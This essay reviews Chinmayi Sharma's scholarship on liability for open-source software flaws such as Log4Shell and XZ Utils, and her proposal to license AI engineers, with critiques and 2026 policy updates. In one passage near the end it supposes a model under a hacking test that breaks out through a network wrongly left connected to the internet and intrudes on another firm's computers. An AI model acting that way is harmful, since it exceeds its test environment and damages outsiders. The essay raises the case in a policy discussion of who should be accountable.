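# Chinmayi Sharma on licensing AI engineers and on liability for software

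## Sharma's career and her work on open-source software and liability

Chinmayi Sharma is an associate professor at Fordham Law School in New York who studies how the law should assign responsibility for harm from software and AI. In her early work, she asks why companies that build products out of free code are so rarely held liable for its flaws. A later article, *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes licensing the people who build commercial AI.

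Before she began teaching, Sharma co-founded a software development company, clerked for a federal judge in Virginia and worked at a telecommunications law firm in Washington. She then held posts at the University of Texas, in its law school and its Strauss Center for International Security and Law, before moving to Fordham. As of June 2026, *Prof Chinmayi Sharma*, her profile at the law and AI think tank LawAI, listed her as an adviser to the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI and as a member of Microsoft's Responsible AI Committee. The institute is a private body, and judges often follow its summaries of the law. Sharma's proposals would make companies including Microsoft responsible for their code.

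Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change for free. A developer posts the code on a hosting site with a licence that permits this, and after that cannot in practice control who uses it. Maintainers, often volunteers, keep the software working by reviewing proposed changes, answering bug reports and writing patches. A vendor is a company that sells or supplies software, which usually contains open-source components.

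The two relevant grounds for a lawsuit are negligence and products liability. In a negligence suit, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused harm by the breach. Products liability makes a seller pay for harm caused by a defect in the product, so the inquiry starts with the product. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, recommends the same focus for AI. In the classic American case, *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a car wheel collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, and New York's highest court held that Buick should have inspected it. Sharma's favourite comparison is also the car, and a vendor that includes someone else's code in its product is in much the same position as Buick.

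### Log4Shell and the argument from the commons

In December 2021 a security researcher warned of a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep a record of what they do. If a program logged a specially written line of text, such as a chat message in the game Minecraft, Log4j could fetch and run code from an attacker's server. The flaw, soon called Log4Shell, had existed since 2013. In *Tragedy of the Digital Commons*, Sharma (2023) reports ten million attempted attacks an hour in the United States and a severity score of ten out of ten. Tenable, a security firm, found the flaw in about a tenth of the systems it assessed. Belgium's defence ministry and the government of Quebec shut down parts of their networks.

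Sharma writes that nearly half of the world's corporate networks suffered a successful attack within five days, but according to the headline in her footnote, attackers *targeted* nearly half. Her figure also conflicts with her statement later in the article that a coordinated response averted mass exploitation.

The events after the discovery matter more for her argument. The volunteers who maintain Log4j quickly released a free patch. Nearly two weeks later, 30 percent of organisations had not begun to look for the flaw in their systems. After four months, 60 percent of the affected devices were still unpatched. (The number of devices is uncertain. The article gives hundreds of millions, while Sharma (2022), in *Open-Source Security*, the essay it grew from, gives nearly three billion.) After almost a year, Iranian hackers used the flaw to get into a US federal agency.

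Sharma builds a general argument from this case, starting with the premise that nearly all software contains open-source code. Synopsys, a firm that audits code, found some in 97 percent of the 2,409 codebases it examined in its 2022 study, and 78 percent of the lines were open source. Her abstract applies the 97 percent figure to all software, which a sample of audited code cannot quite support, but her argument does not depend on a difference of a few percentage points.

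She then argues that open source is an impure public good. Economists call a good public if nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Open-source code meets both conditions, because its developers chose to let anyone use it and copying it takes nothing away from the original, just as printing another *Moby Dick* takes nothing away from the text. Maintenance meets only the first condition, because a maintainer who spends the evening on one bug report cannot spend it on another.

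Vendors can profit from open-source software without paying for its upkeep, and Sharma says many do. She calls them "Irresponsible Consumers" and contrasts them with companies such as Google, about a tenth of whose developers contribute to open-source projects. Some free riders would pay if enough others did, but others never will because they expect Google to maintain any library it also needs. The harm from a failure falls largely on outsiders, such as hospital patients and water customers, who did not choose the library. Nobody has a complete record of which products contain which components, so customers who wanted to punish careless vendors could not easily identify them.

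So Sharma concludes that the market will not secure open source by itself. She describes the standoff as a game of chicken and, a paragraph later, as a prisoner's dilemma, but the two games predict different outcomes. Suppose a library costs $100,000 a year to maintain. If it is worth $1 million a year to one large company, that company will pay the full cost if it must, and the library survives for everyone else to use for free, which is closer to chicken. If the library is worth $5,000 a year to each of a hundred companies, they face a prisoner's dilemma. They would gain as a group from maintaining it, but any company that paid alone would lose money, so the library decays unless someone collects the money. Among Sharma's examples, Google's spending looks like the first case, while the small water utility running on a library that its developers may have abandoned looks like the second.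 Her conclusion is therefore strongest for obscure components that matter a great deal to a scattered set of users.

She also cites research in which companies that paid staff to contribute to open-source projects got up to twice the productive value from the software. If that holds widely, many free riders are misjudging their own interest, and better information could persuade some of them to contribute without the compulsion she wants.

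### Is it a tragedy of the commons?

The phrase comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who described a shared pasture where each herder adds one more cow until together they graze it bare. Sharma recognizes that code, unlike grass, does not run out, and she identifies maintainers' time as the scarce resource.

That repair only partly works. A company that downloads Log4j and never contacts anyone takes no time from its maintainers. Users take up maintainers' time when they file reports, propose changes, or send security questionnaires. An Epic Games employee once sent a volunteer one with more than a hundred questions. Popularity also adds work indirectly, since a widely used library brings more reports and attracts more attackers. But the typical free rider fails to contribute to the software's upkeep rather than using up a shared resource. This is a problem of too little supply, which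 economists would normally classify as free riding on a public good.

The label in Sharma's title would matter if it led her to the wrong remedies, but her remedies fit the better diagnosis even if the title does not. The remedy for an overgrazed pasture is to limit the herd through fees or quotas. Sharma rejects fees and restrictions on use because they would end what makes the code open, and she asks for more contributions instead.

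### Who would have to do what

Sharma sets out a range of tools, from subsidy to compulsion, but does not draft a statute. She says bluntly that the voluntary tools have failed.

| Remedy in *Tragedy of the Digital Commons* | Who would bear the duty | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Designate open-source development as critical infrastructure and its upkeep as a "National Critical Function" | Federal government | Gives no power over companies by itself |
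| Report which open-source components are in use, through ingredient lists called software bills of materials | Companies whose failure could be catastrophic; a Census survey could gather similar data | Yes |
| Bring open-source projects into the bodies that share threat information | Federal agencies and industry groups | No |
| Certify that the open-source projects inside a product are well maintained | Companies that build critical-infrastructure software | Yes, through government purchasing rules |
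| Pay for upkeep through appropriations, grants, tax credits and free security checks | Congress and federal agencies | A matter of budgets |
| Meet minimum security standards | Companies that gain commercially from open source | Yes, with penalties |

None of the duties in the middle column fall on volunteers. Sharma would also have agencies and companies apply for grants on behalf of the projects they depend on, so volunteers wouldn't have to. The sums are small by federal standards. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry-backed group, asked the White House for $147.9 million, and a grant of $50,000 can make a real difference to a single critical project.

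The last row is the most important but has the least detail. Sharma leaves open whether the standards would apply above some threshold of revenue, profit or users, or only to software that supports vital functions. To prevent a flood of lawsuits, she suggests a safe harbour that would give companies that comply in good faith immunity when, say, a foreign state attacks them. She also raises the possibility of shielding companies that had contributed diligently to the library that failed.

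She chooses vendors because they are the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. They decide which components go into a product, and she cites an industry guide that puts the cost of fixing a component during coding at about one percent of the cost of replacing it after release. That figure fits Log4Shell poorly, because nobody had reported the flaw when most vendors adopted Log4j, so no check against known flaws at that stage would have caught it. As Sharma had noted in the earlier essay, only vendors who scanned again later had a chance of catching it. A duty to keep checking for flaws and to patch quickly would have helped in 2021.

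### From standards to lawsuits

In her writing for *Lawfare*, a website on law and national security, Sharma goes further towards liability. Her best known piece there is about the Securing Open Source Software Act, a Senate bill of September 2022. The bill would have required the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to publish a framework for judging the risk of open-source components, apply it to the government's own software, and study whether critical industries could use it voluntarily. Nine months after Log4Shell became world news, 30 percent of applications that used Log4j still contained a vulnerable version. In *The Securing Open Source Software Act Is Good*, Sharma, Meyers and Howison (2022) support the bill but complain that it would not change vendors' incentives. They think vendors should have to scan for flaws regularly and push out fixes, much as carmakers run recalls.

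The piece is for open-source advocates who distrust government mandates and mainly want money. Sharma and colleagues argue that liability would bring that money, because a vendor that is liable for flaws in a library has a reason to help fix the library at its source, where the fix is cheapest. This is plausible, but they do not consider that vendors could instead drop small projects for a few well-known ones or write more code in-house.

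In her July essay, Sharma had written that a better allocation of resources could have avoided Log4Shell. In November she and her co-authors conceded that more funding or better tools were "arguably, unlikely to help", since volunteers had patched the flaw rapidly. The later view fits the facts better. Log4Shell is evidence that vendors were slow, and Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, is a better example of underfunded maintainers. OpenSSL then protected two-thirds of the internet's websites with a budget of $2,000 and four developers, only one of them full time.

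In March 2023 the Biden administration adopted much of this position in its National Cybersecurity Strategy, which called for legislation to make software makers liable and said that responsibility should not fall on the open-source developer of a component. The strategy left open what kind of liability to impose. Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky, a Fordham colleague who specialises in tort law, addressed this in "Who's Afraid of Products Liability? Cybersecurity and the Defect Model", which Woods (2024), in *Software Liability and Insurance*, dates to 19 October 2023. They prefer products liability to negligence as the basis for a federal scheme. According to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023), this is because products liability would create better incentives for security, cope better with hard legal questions, and help close the gap in knowledge between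 industry and the courts.

If a hospital lost its records because a vendor shipped a version of Log4j with the known flaw, a negligence suit would require the hospital to prove what a careful vendor does about patching, and the vendor would hold most of the evidence. Under a defect model, the hospital could point to the product. The difference is limited, however, because the test for defective designs that the American Law Institute endorsed in 1998 weighs a product's risks against its usefulness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that this is more like negligence than like liability without fault. Ordinary products liability also covers only injury and damage to property, while most of the losses from Log4Shell were downtime and staff hours. A federal scheme would have to cover financial loss expressly to be of much use to Log4Shell's victims.

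### Should the volunteers be liable too?

Almost everyone in this debate would exempt the people who write open-source code from liability. *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), a study by the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, found no article in its sample that endorsed including them. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, disagrees with the exemption in *Tainted Source Code* (2025). He considers it impractical to make vendors inspect everything they use, because of how developers build and maintain software. Products contain hundreds of components, many of those depend on further components, and updates arrive constantly. Only 11 percent of open-source projects are actively maintained, by one industry count that he cites, and about 7 million of 11.8 million projects have a single maintainer.

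Choi's alternative borrows from the law on tainted food and blood. At common law, a person who gives away bad food gets no special protection for being generous. Legislatures later added limited safe harbours for donors. Choi would treat donated code the same way, with separate rules for "code donors", "code banks" and protected speech.

The lead example is XZ Utils, a compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers that Lasse Collin maintained alone, unpaid, as a hobby. Starting in 2021, someone using the name "JiaT75" helped with the project while other pseudonymous accounts pressed Collin to hand over control. He agreed in January 2023. In February 2024, JiaT75 hid a backdoor in a routine update. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed it before the big distributors had released it widely.

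The XZ attack weakens Sharma's case, because a vendor that scanned diligently for known flaws would have found nothing. The malicious update came from the project's own trusted maintainer. But the attack also does little to support suing people who donate code. The culprit is anonymous and beyond the reach of any court, which leaves Collin, an exhausted volunteer who was deceived. Liability looks more promising for whoever distributes code at scale, since a distributor has staff, money and a chance to check the code.

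Sharma argues that holding volunteers liable for the code they donate would drive them away, and one episode suggests she may be right. When the Python Package Index, a large library of free code, required two-factor login for its most downloaded projects, developers of very popular packages threatened to quit. The threat of a lawsuit would presumably provoke a stronger reaction, though people who threaten to quit may not do so. Her co-author John Speed Meyers has also changed his position, and in 2024 he co-wrote a piece questioning the conventional wisdom on liability and open source.

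Her own article gives Choi some support. Sharma admits that even a diligent company may be technically unable to list all its open-source components, which is in tension with the claim that vendors are best placed to secure them. Narrowing the duty can reconcile the two positions. It is practical today to make vendors patch *known* flaws in components that they can identify, and this would have covered most of the Log4Shell backlog. Choi's objection has force against a duty to find unknown flaws in everything they ship.

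### The law in late 2026

European Union law now largely matches Sharma's position. She praised the 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act because it exempted open-source software developed outside commercial activity, and the Act adopted in 2024 keeps that exemption. It requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over the components they use in their products, including open-source ones, and to report flaws they find to the components' maintainers. Foundations and similar bodies that support commercially used projects have lighter duties. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws to the authorities since September 2026, and most of the other obligations start in December 2027.

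The new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Choi quotes the two relevant recitals, under which software counts as a product for no-fault liability but free software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, which is close to the allocation Sharma wanted. Only private individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a business cannot claim for a network outage.

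American software vendors remain well protected from liability. Choi recounts that since the mid-1990s courts have mostly left software failures to contract law, particularly where the loss is purely financial, and software contracts disclaim nearly all liability. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, calls the result "(near-)immunity in tort". The open-source bill was reintroduced in 2023 and cleared a Senate committee by 11 votes to 1, according to Barracuda's *Open-source software security bill advances* (2023), but it concerned risk assessment and never included vendor liability. A month into the second Trump administration, Dempsey (2025) wrote that one would normally assume the Biden strategy's call for liability to be dead, then tried to persuade the new administration that secure software served its goals.

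Even if Congress were willing to act, it would face a problem of scale, because a single software fault can injure a huge number of customers at once. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, asks what should happen after a court has found a vendor liable for such a fault. Log4Shell shows how bad this could get, because a great many vendors used the same vulnerable library in their products. Insurance can help ensure that victims are paid, as Woods argues, but an insurer that covers many of those vendors would face all their claims at about the same time. Sharma's safe harbour would reduce the number of claims, but it would leave some victims without compensation.

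All of these rules depend on knowing what counts as open source, which is much less clear for AI. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Parth Nobel, Alan Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that the choice between "open" and "closed", carried over from ordinary software, is misleading for AI. An AI system has many components, from computing power to human labour, and each can be more or less open, with different consequences for safety, competition and national security. A company can publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) but keep the training data secret. Outsiders can then run and modify the model, but they cannot read it for flaws as a volunteer can read Log4j's code.

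## Why Sharma would license engineers rather than models or companies

Sharma first proposed licensing AI engineers in *Setting a Higher Bar* (December 2023). A month earlier, OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back within a week. She thought this showed that companies will not restrain themselves once safety means giving up an advantage. By March 2024 she had drafted a full article. Schneier on Security reproduced its abstract in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) and noted that people have argued about licensing software engineers for decades. The draft abstract mentions only technical standards, but the version published in 2025 adds ethical ones, which are harder to justify.

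Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, uses "professionalization" for a package of five things:

- required courses at accredited universities
- a compulsory licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products
- independent bodies that write and update technical guidelines and codes of conduct
- penalties for breaking them, up to loss of the licence
- malpractice suits in which expert testimony about what competent engineers do sets the standard.

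Academic researchers and open-source volunteers would not need a licence, because they are not building for public consumption. Sharma's argument for putting the burden on individual engineers has four premises.

### 1. AI harms come from engineering decisions

Engineers choose the data, the type of model, its settings and its tests. Sharma divides their mistakes into technical errors, which make a system inaccurate, and ethical errors, which make it illegitimate. Training a model on Seattle house prices and using it to value homes in Oaxaca is a technical error. Training a chatbot on 8chan, a message board notorious for extremist posts, is an ethical error. Building a system at all can also be an ethical error, and she gives predictive policing as a possible example.

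Sharma opens with the rush in 2020 to build AI tools for COVID-19, when developers produced hundreds within months. One team built, tested and deployed a scan reader within four weeks and boasted of 1,300 screenings a day across sixteen hospitals. In 2021 Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 models that read chest scans and found none fit for clinical use. Some developers had used young children's scans as their COVID-free examples, so a model could score well by distinguishing children from adults. Besides this technical error, Sharma points to an ethical one, the decision to market unfinished tools to desperate hospitals.

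Her verdict on these tools, "useless at best", is a little too harsh. Another review in her footnotes covered 731 models and found five that predicted patients' outcomes adequately in studies at low risk of bias. A bigger problem for her remedy is that the 62 models came from research papers, and she would exempt research, so a licence would have mattered only when somebody put such a model into a hospital.

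Her example of an ethical choice is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and sentencing. A high score meant about the same chance of reoffending regardless of the defendant's race. But among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely to have received a higher risk score.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, and 30 of 100 in group B. In both groups, 60 percent of people with a high score reoffend and 20 percent of people with a low score do. For the totals to come out right, 75 people in A and 25 in B must have high scores. Of the 50 people in A who never reoffend, 30 have a high score, or 60 percent. Of the 70 such people in B, only 10 do, or 14 percent. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general relation in 2017:

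false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of high scorers who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Unless the score never wrongly flags anyone, two groups with different p and the same v cannot have both the same false-positive rate and the same m, so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness to give up.

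Sharma objects that engineers make this choice today, often without any training for it. But it is unclear why trained engineers should make it either. Legislators and judges should decide how many harmless people a court may detain to catch one dangerous one. Sharma partly agrees, since she does not want engineers to decide such things "in isolation" and would train them to work with outside experts.

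Many harms also seem to start with executives, who decide what to build and when to release it. Sharma replies that executives lack the expertise to know what is feasible or wise, and that a hospital board cannot cut budgets so far that its doctors would have to commit malpractice. The hospital comparison shows what a licence could do once it exists, but not that the harm began with the engineers. Her abstract says that some engineers "are told not to" build better systems, which is a business decision. But she needs only the weaker claim that bad decisions have to pass through an engineer who could stop them.

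Licensing engineers would not prevent every harm from AI. Clearview AI released a face-recognition tool of a kind that Google had built but held back as too dangerous. Sharma says Clearview's founder had no real AI engineering talent and worked from free code and research papers. Under her system he would be practising without a licence, and the authorities would have to catch him. Misuse is another problem, since a fraudster can clone a voice with software that has no defect. Her best answer to misuse is that a profession could set rules on release, such as a ban on open-sourcing highly capable models.

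Models also behave in ways that nobody designed. Sharma accepts that engineers can guide a model's training but cannot force it to behave in a specific way. She thinks this makes the choices they do control more important. That seems right for a system that only reads scans. But a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list, so Sharma asks for the impossible when she counts failure to test for an "unforeseen use case" as a technical error.

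### 2. Competition rewards speed, and buyers cannot judge quality

According to Sharma, the large companies already had systems like ChatGPT in 2022 but held them back because they worried about false answers and bigotry. After ChatGPT came out, they could no longer wait. Companies across the industry also cut their safety and ethics teams.

Customers can't punish careless companies because they can't tell good AI from bad. Sharma's best example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It was accurate, but it had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because doctors had treated them early and aggressively. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to treat would have withheld the care that kept those patients alive. The researchers noticed the problem only because they had made the model fairly transparent, which most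 models are not.

Hospitals and banks can protect themselves by running trials, hiring testers and writing penalties into contracts. Sharma replies that experts get fooled too, and cites a model for detecting sepsis that caught far fewer cases than its maker reported. But outside researchers exposed that shortfall without any licensing system, so independent testing can catch some of the flaws that buyers miss.

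Testing does much less to protect people who are not customers. A police force may know exactly how often its software misidentifies people and buy it anyway, because the people it wrongly arrests have no say in the purchase. As Sharma puts it, "While a city commissions the bridge, its citizens suffer the collapse." This is the stronger half of the premise, and the problem would remain even if every buyer were an expert.

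### 3. Government is too slow, short of experts and open to capture

Sharma writes that engineers once considered cleaning the training data the gold standard for preventing bias but now consider it insufficient, so a statute that prescribed it would already be out of date. Agencies cannot match the salaries AI companies pay, and in 2021 more than twice as many new AI PhDs went into industry as into academia. Regulators therefore depend on the companies for expertise, and the companies lobby for rules that suit them.

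Sharma's main example of outdated law is weaker than it looks. American and European rules singled out models trained with more than a set amount of computation. She says lawmakers had "hardcoded" these thresholds, and that no widely available model met them at the time. But President Biden's 2023 order required the commerce department to keep the American threshold up to date, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the European one. GPT-4 also probably exceeded the European threshold, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took about twice that much computation.

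Events since then support her distrust of government, though mostly because the White House has withdrawn rules or chosen not to impose them. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before it could become outdated. In May 2026 he called off the signing of a new order on reviewing advanced models, saying he wanted nothing to get in the way of America's lead over China. Fortune (2026) reported that the order he signed in June made the review voluntary. By August, companies could submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before its release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026).

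On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that in December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Neither the accord nor the December commitments are legally binding.

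Sharma objected to similar promises in 2023 because they contained no objective standard. Outside auditors are an improvement, but each company hires its own, and an AI auditor needs no licence and answers to no professional body. It might be easier to start by licensing the auditors than by licensing every engineer.

Other governments have done better than Sharma expected. Since August 2025 the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. Independent experts drafted the code of practice that fills in the details. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments can evidently find experts and leave the details to them when they want to.

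Lack of will is the main reason Congress has not regulated AI models, and this is a problem for Sharma's proposal because only a legislature can make a licence compulsory. A Congress too close to the industry to regulate its models is unlikely to regulate its engineers. Sharma's best reply would be that Congress would have to act only once, and the profession could then update its own rules.

### 4. Engineers have the knowledge, and their interests differ from their employers'

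If an engineer refuses to skip a safety test today, the company can give the job to a colleague. Under Sharma's system, the colleague would also risk losing their licence, as would anyone the company hired instead, so replacing the engineer who objected would gain the company little. This is her best argument for licensing individuals. It doesn't rely on engineers having unusual courage, as long as the rule is clear and unlicensed substitutes are scarce.

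Licensing engineers depends on their caring about something besides their employer's success, and the crisis that prompted Sharma's essay gives reason for doubt. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many had a financial stake in the company, and many thought the board had behaved badly, so the letter is little evidence that they opposed safety. Still, they sided with management against a board that was legally bound to serve the company's mission rather than its investors. Sharma thinks many engineers already want to do good, and she predicts that a profession would turn this into a shared culture. But the rule against skipping tests would also have to work on engineers who don't share that culture.

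A licence also protects engineers less than it might seem to. In 1980 New Jersey's highest court ruled against Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company who had refused to continue work on a medicine containing saccharin. The court accepted that a professional code can sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but it ruled against her partly because the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid continuing the research. An AI engineer relying on a general promise to "do no harm" could lose in the same way. A specific written rule, such as a ban on releasing an untested medical model, would give a court a clearer basis for protecting the engineer.

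Whistleblower laws offer some of the same protection without creating a profession. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Staff can report to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a bad COVID-19 scan reader or an unfair risk score would not normally qualify. Sharma also wants to protect engineers who refuse to create a danger, not just those who report one.

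Sharma would also have engineers share safety information with colleagues at rival companies. The American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new techniques for personal gain, and Congress has limited the enforcement of patents on surgical procedures against other doctors. Companies would object that incident reports contain trade secrets. Sharma answers that "basic public safety is not a competitive advantage".

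Finally, a licence belongs to the engineer, who could leave to found a rival company and show the licence to investors. This is the weakest of the three benefits. Sharma cites estimates that training a system costs $4 million and could cost $500 million within ten years. A licence might help a founder build products on somebody else's model, but it would not cover the cost of training a new one.

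### Licences for people, models and companies

Sharma gives three main reasons against licensing models or companies. Checks on a finished product come too late, because by then it is hard to inspect and its flaws are hard to undo. High compliance costs protect incumbents, and she finds it suspicious that large AI companies support a licensing agency. And if only approved companies or models can operate, talented engineers will gather around the companies that already have approval.

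The concern about costs applies to her own plan too. A start-up would have to compete for scarce licensed engineers and pay for their malpractice insurance, which Google could do far more easily.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the best case for checking models. They argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and that once a model is out, it is hard to prevent misuse or stop copies from spreading. They therefore want risk assessments and outside scrutiny before release, with licensing as one way to enforce them. Anthropic's Mythos model is an example. In *White House working group on AI*, a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Hardin (2026) called the model a "wakeup call" and said it could have wreaked havoc on the internet. Nobody doubted that its engineers were competent. The danger came from what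 the finished model could do, which an examination of the engineers would not have revealed.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing companies in September 2023, with an independent body that could audit them. Licensing companies is attractive because a company controls the budget, the security and the release date, and no single engineer controls all three.

| | Engineers | Models | Companies |
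|---|---|---|---|
| What is examined | Training, competence and conduct | Abilities, flaws and safeguards | Security, testing and management |
| When | Before practice, and after complaints | Before release, possibly before training | Before development, then at intervals |
| By whom | A board of engineers and lay members | An agency or approved testers | An agency |
| Penalty | Fine, suspension or loss of licence | Blocked or withdrawn release | Fine or loss of the right to operate |
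| Effect on small firms | Founders gain a credential but pay more for staff | Testing is costly unless small models are exempt | Fixed costs weigh most on them |
| Ways round it | Unlicensed staff, "research" projects, work abroad | Staying below the threshold, changes after approval | Shell companies, foreign suppliers |

Medicine, Sharma's favourite comparison, regulates practitioners, organisations and products. States license doctors and hospitals, and the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. She mentions drug approvals to show that patients cannot judge a pill by looking at it. Since she accepts that regulation has a supporting role, her argument is better read as a case for licensing engineers as well as models and companies, rather than instead of them.

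## How licensing would work, and the objections to it

In the last part of *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma describes the institutions a profession of AI engineers would need, in roughly the order older professions built theirs. Universities come first, then associations with codes of conduct, then a compulsory licence and discipline. She admits this could take years.

### Degrees, a federal board and a rulebook

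Many leading universities already offer AI degrees, and Sharma sees a standard curriculum forming in the overlap between their courses. But very few require a course in safety, security or ethics. She would make these subjects compulsory and also require students to learn about related fields, as American psychiatrists must learn some neurology.

American states license most professions, but Sharma wants a single federal licence because AI products don't stay in one state. Pilots and the operators of nuclear reactors already hold federal licences. (Another precedent in her footnotes does not hold up. She describes *Flytenow v. FAA*, a 2015 case, as requiring a developer of flight-simulation software to get a federal licence. Flytenow was a website that matched private pilots with passengers, and it was the pilots who would have needed commercial licences.)

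Congress would create a licensing board of engineers and lay members. Sharma wants lay members because engineers are poor at guessing what the public values. In one online consultation she cites, 56 percent of participants agreed that AI should prioritise marginalised communities, 25 percent disagreed and 18 percent were unsure. Lay members would bring these differing views to the board, though its decisions would still go against some of them.

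The board would start by defining AI engineering. Sharma says training a model must count and configuring one probably does, but she leaves open whether compiling the data or testing the model does. She would rather have a board set the definition than Congress, because a board can change it. The board might create several grades of licence, or let unlicensed staff take over routine work, as dental hygienists took over some of dentists' work.

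Sharma models the rulebook on psychiatry's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. Thousands of experts spent six years on the fifth edition, reviewing the research, drafting criteria, testing them in the field and inviting public comment. By comparison, she calls the existing AI standards "threadbare", including the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists.

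The manual is an odd choice in one respect, because psychiatrists use it to decide what a patient has, while AI engineers mainly need rules about what to do. Its field trials are worth copying, though. They measured how often clinicians using the same draft criteria agreed on a diagnosis. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of clinicians scored only 0.28 for major depression. A board should know how consistently people apply a rule before it takes away anyone's licence for breaking it. But six years is too long for AI, since ChatGPT did not exist six years ago. The board would have to revise its rules piece by piece, as American psychiatrists now do.

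Colleagues and members of the public could complain about an engineer. The board would investigate, hold a formal hearing in serious cases and allow appeals. It could censure or fine the engineer, order more training, or suspend or revoke the licence. It could also limit a licence to certain kinds of work, so that an engineer who had done poor work on a medical model might still be allowed to build games.

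### The Hyatt Regency rule

In July 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The engineers had planned to hang both walkways, one above the other, from the same steel rods. During construction the plan changed to two sets of shorter rods, one from the roof to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower. The upper walkway's beams then had to carry both walkways, which doubled the load on the connections that failed.

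In Sharma's account, an engineer approved the change orally and assumed that a colleague would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held instead that the engineer whose seal is on the final design is responsible for all of it. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers. Sharma wants the AI profession to adopt the same rule, so that whoever gives a product final approval is responsible for everything from the choice of data to the last safety test.

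The rule would give one person a strong reason to ask questions that everyone else assumes somebody has asked. William Saunders, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at a Senate hearing that the company often promised customers a release date before working out how much safety testing would fit (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). An engineer who had to sign for the result, and could lose a licence over it, would have reason to object to that schedule.

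But at the Hyatt, anyone who had calculated the forces on one connection would have seen the mistake. AI engineers often have no such calculation to do. At the same hearing, Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, said there was no mature science of how the data that goes into a model affects what comes out. She compared it to baking without knowing what each ingredient does. An engineer can still check that the team documented its data, ran the agreed tests and fixed the faults it found. It seems fair to punish someone who signed without checking those things, but much less fair to punish someone for model behaviour that no available test would have revealed.

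### Research, free models and tests that go wrong

Sharma exempts researchers and open-source volunteers, comparing them to doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory and so are not practising medicine. But if the profession banned the open release of highly capable models, as she suggests it might, Meta could not order its engineers to release one.

The exemption and the ban are consistent if the ban applies only to people who need a licence. But then a group of volunteers could publish a model that Meta's engineers could not, even though the model would pose the same danger to the public.

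Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway released for free, is a harder case. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the data used to train models of this kind contained images of child sexual abuse. Sharma gives the use of such data as an example of an ethical error, but her exemption would probably cover LAION, which compiled the data, because it is a non-profit that publishes its work openly. David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, told the senators that Runway had taken down its copy of the model only a few weeks earlier, and that other people had since uploaded dozens more. He wanted no exemption for open models in any AI law.

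Sharma could keep the exemption for small projects and require a licensed engineer to approve the release of any powerful model, free or not. This would cover the releases that matter most, but it would also put a legal burden on some unpaid developers, which she argued against in her work on open-source software.

Tests are a problem too, because the harm they cause doesn't come from a product in a customer's hands. For example, a company could test a model's hacking skills inside a simulated network that an engineer has mistakenly left connected to the internet, and the model might then break into another firm's computers.

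It is unclear whether the people who ran that test would need a licence. They work for a company that sells AI, but Sharma leaves testing to the board, and experiments inside a laboratory look like the research she exempts. Her comparison with medicine suggests that a licence should instead depend on whether the work could harm outsiders. Doctors who experiment on patients normally need an ethics committee's approval, even if nothing is for sale, because the experiment can hurt someone. A rule requiring a licensed engineer to confirm that a dangerous test is cut off from the internet would be easy to write and check.

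### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. A model has no livelihood to lose, so only a person can be disciplined. The Hyatt rule at least makes clear which person, since the engineer who approves a design is responsible for it no matter who drew it.

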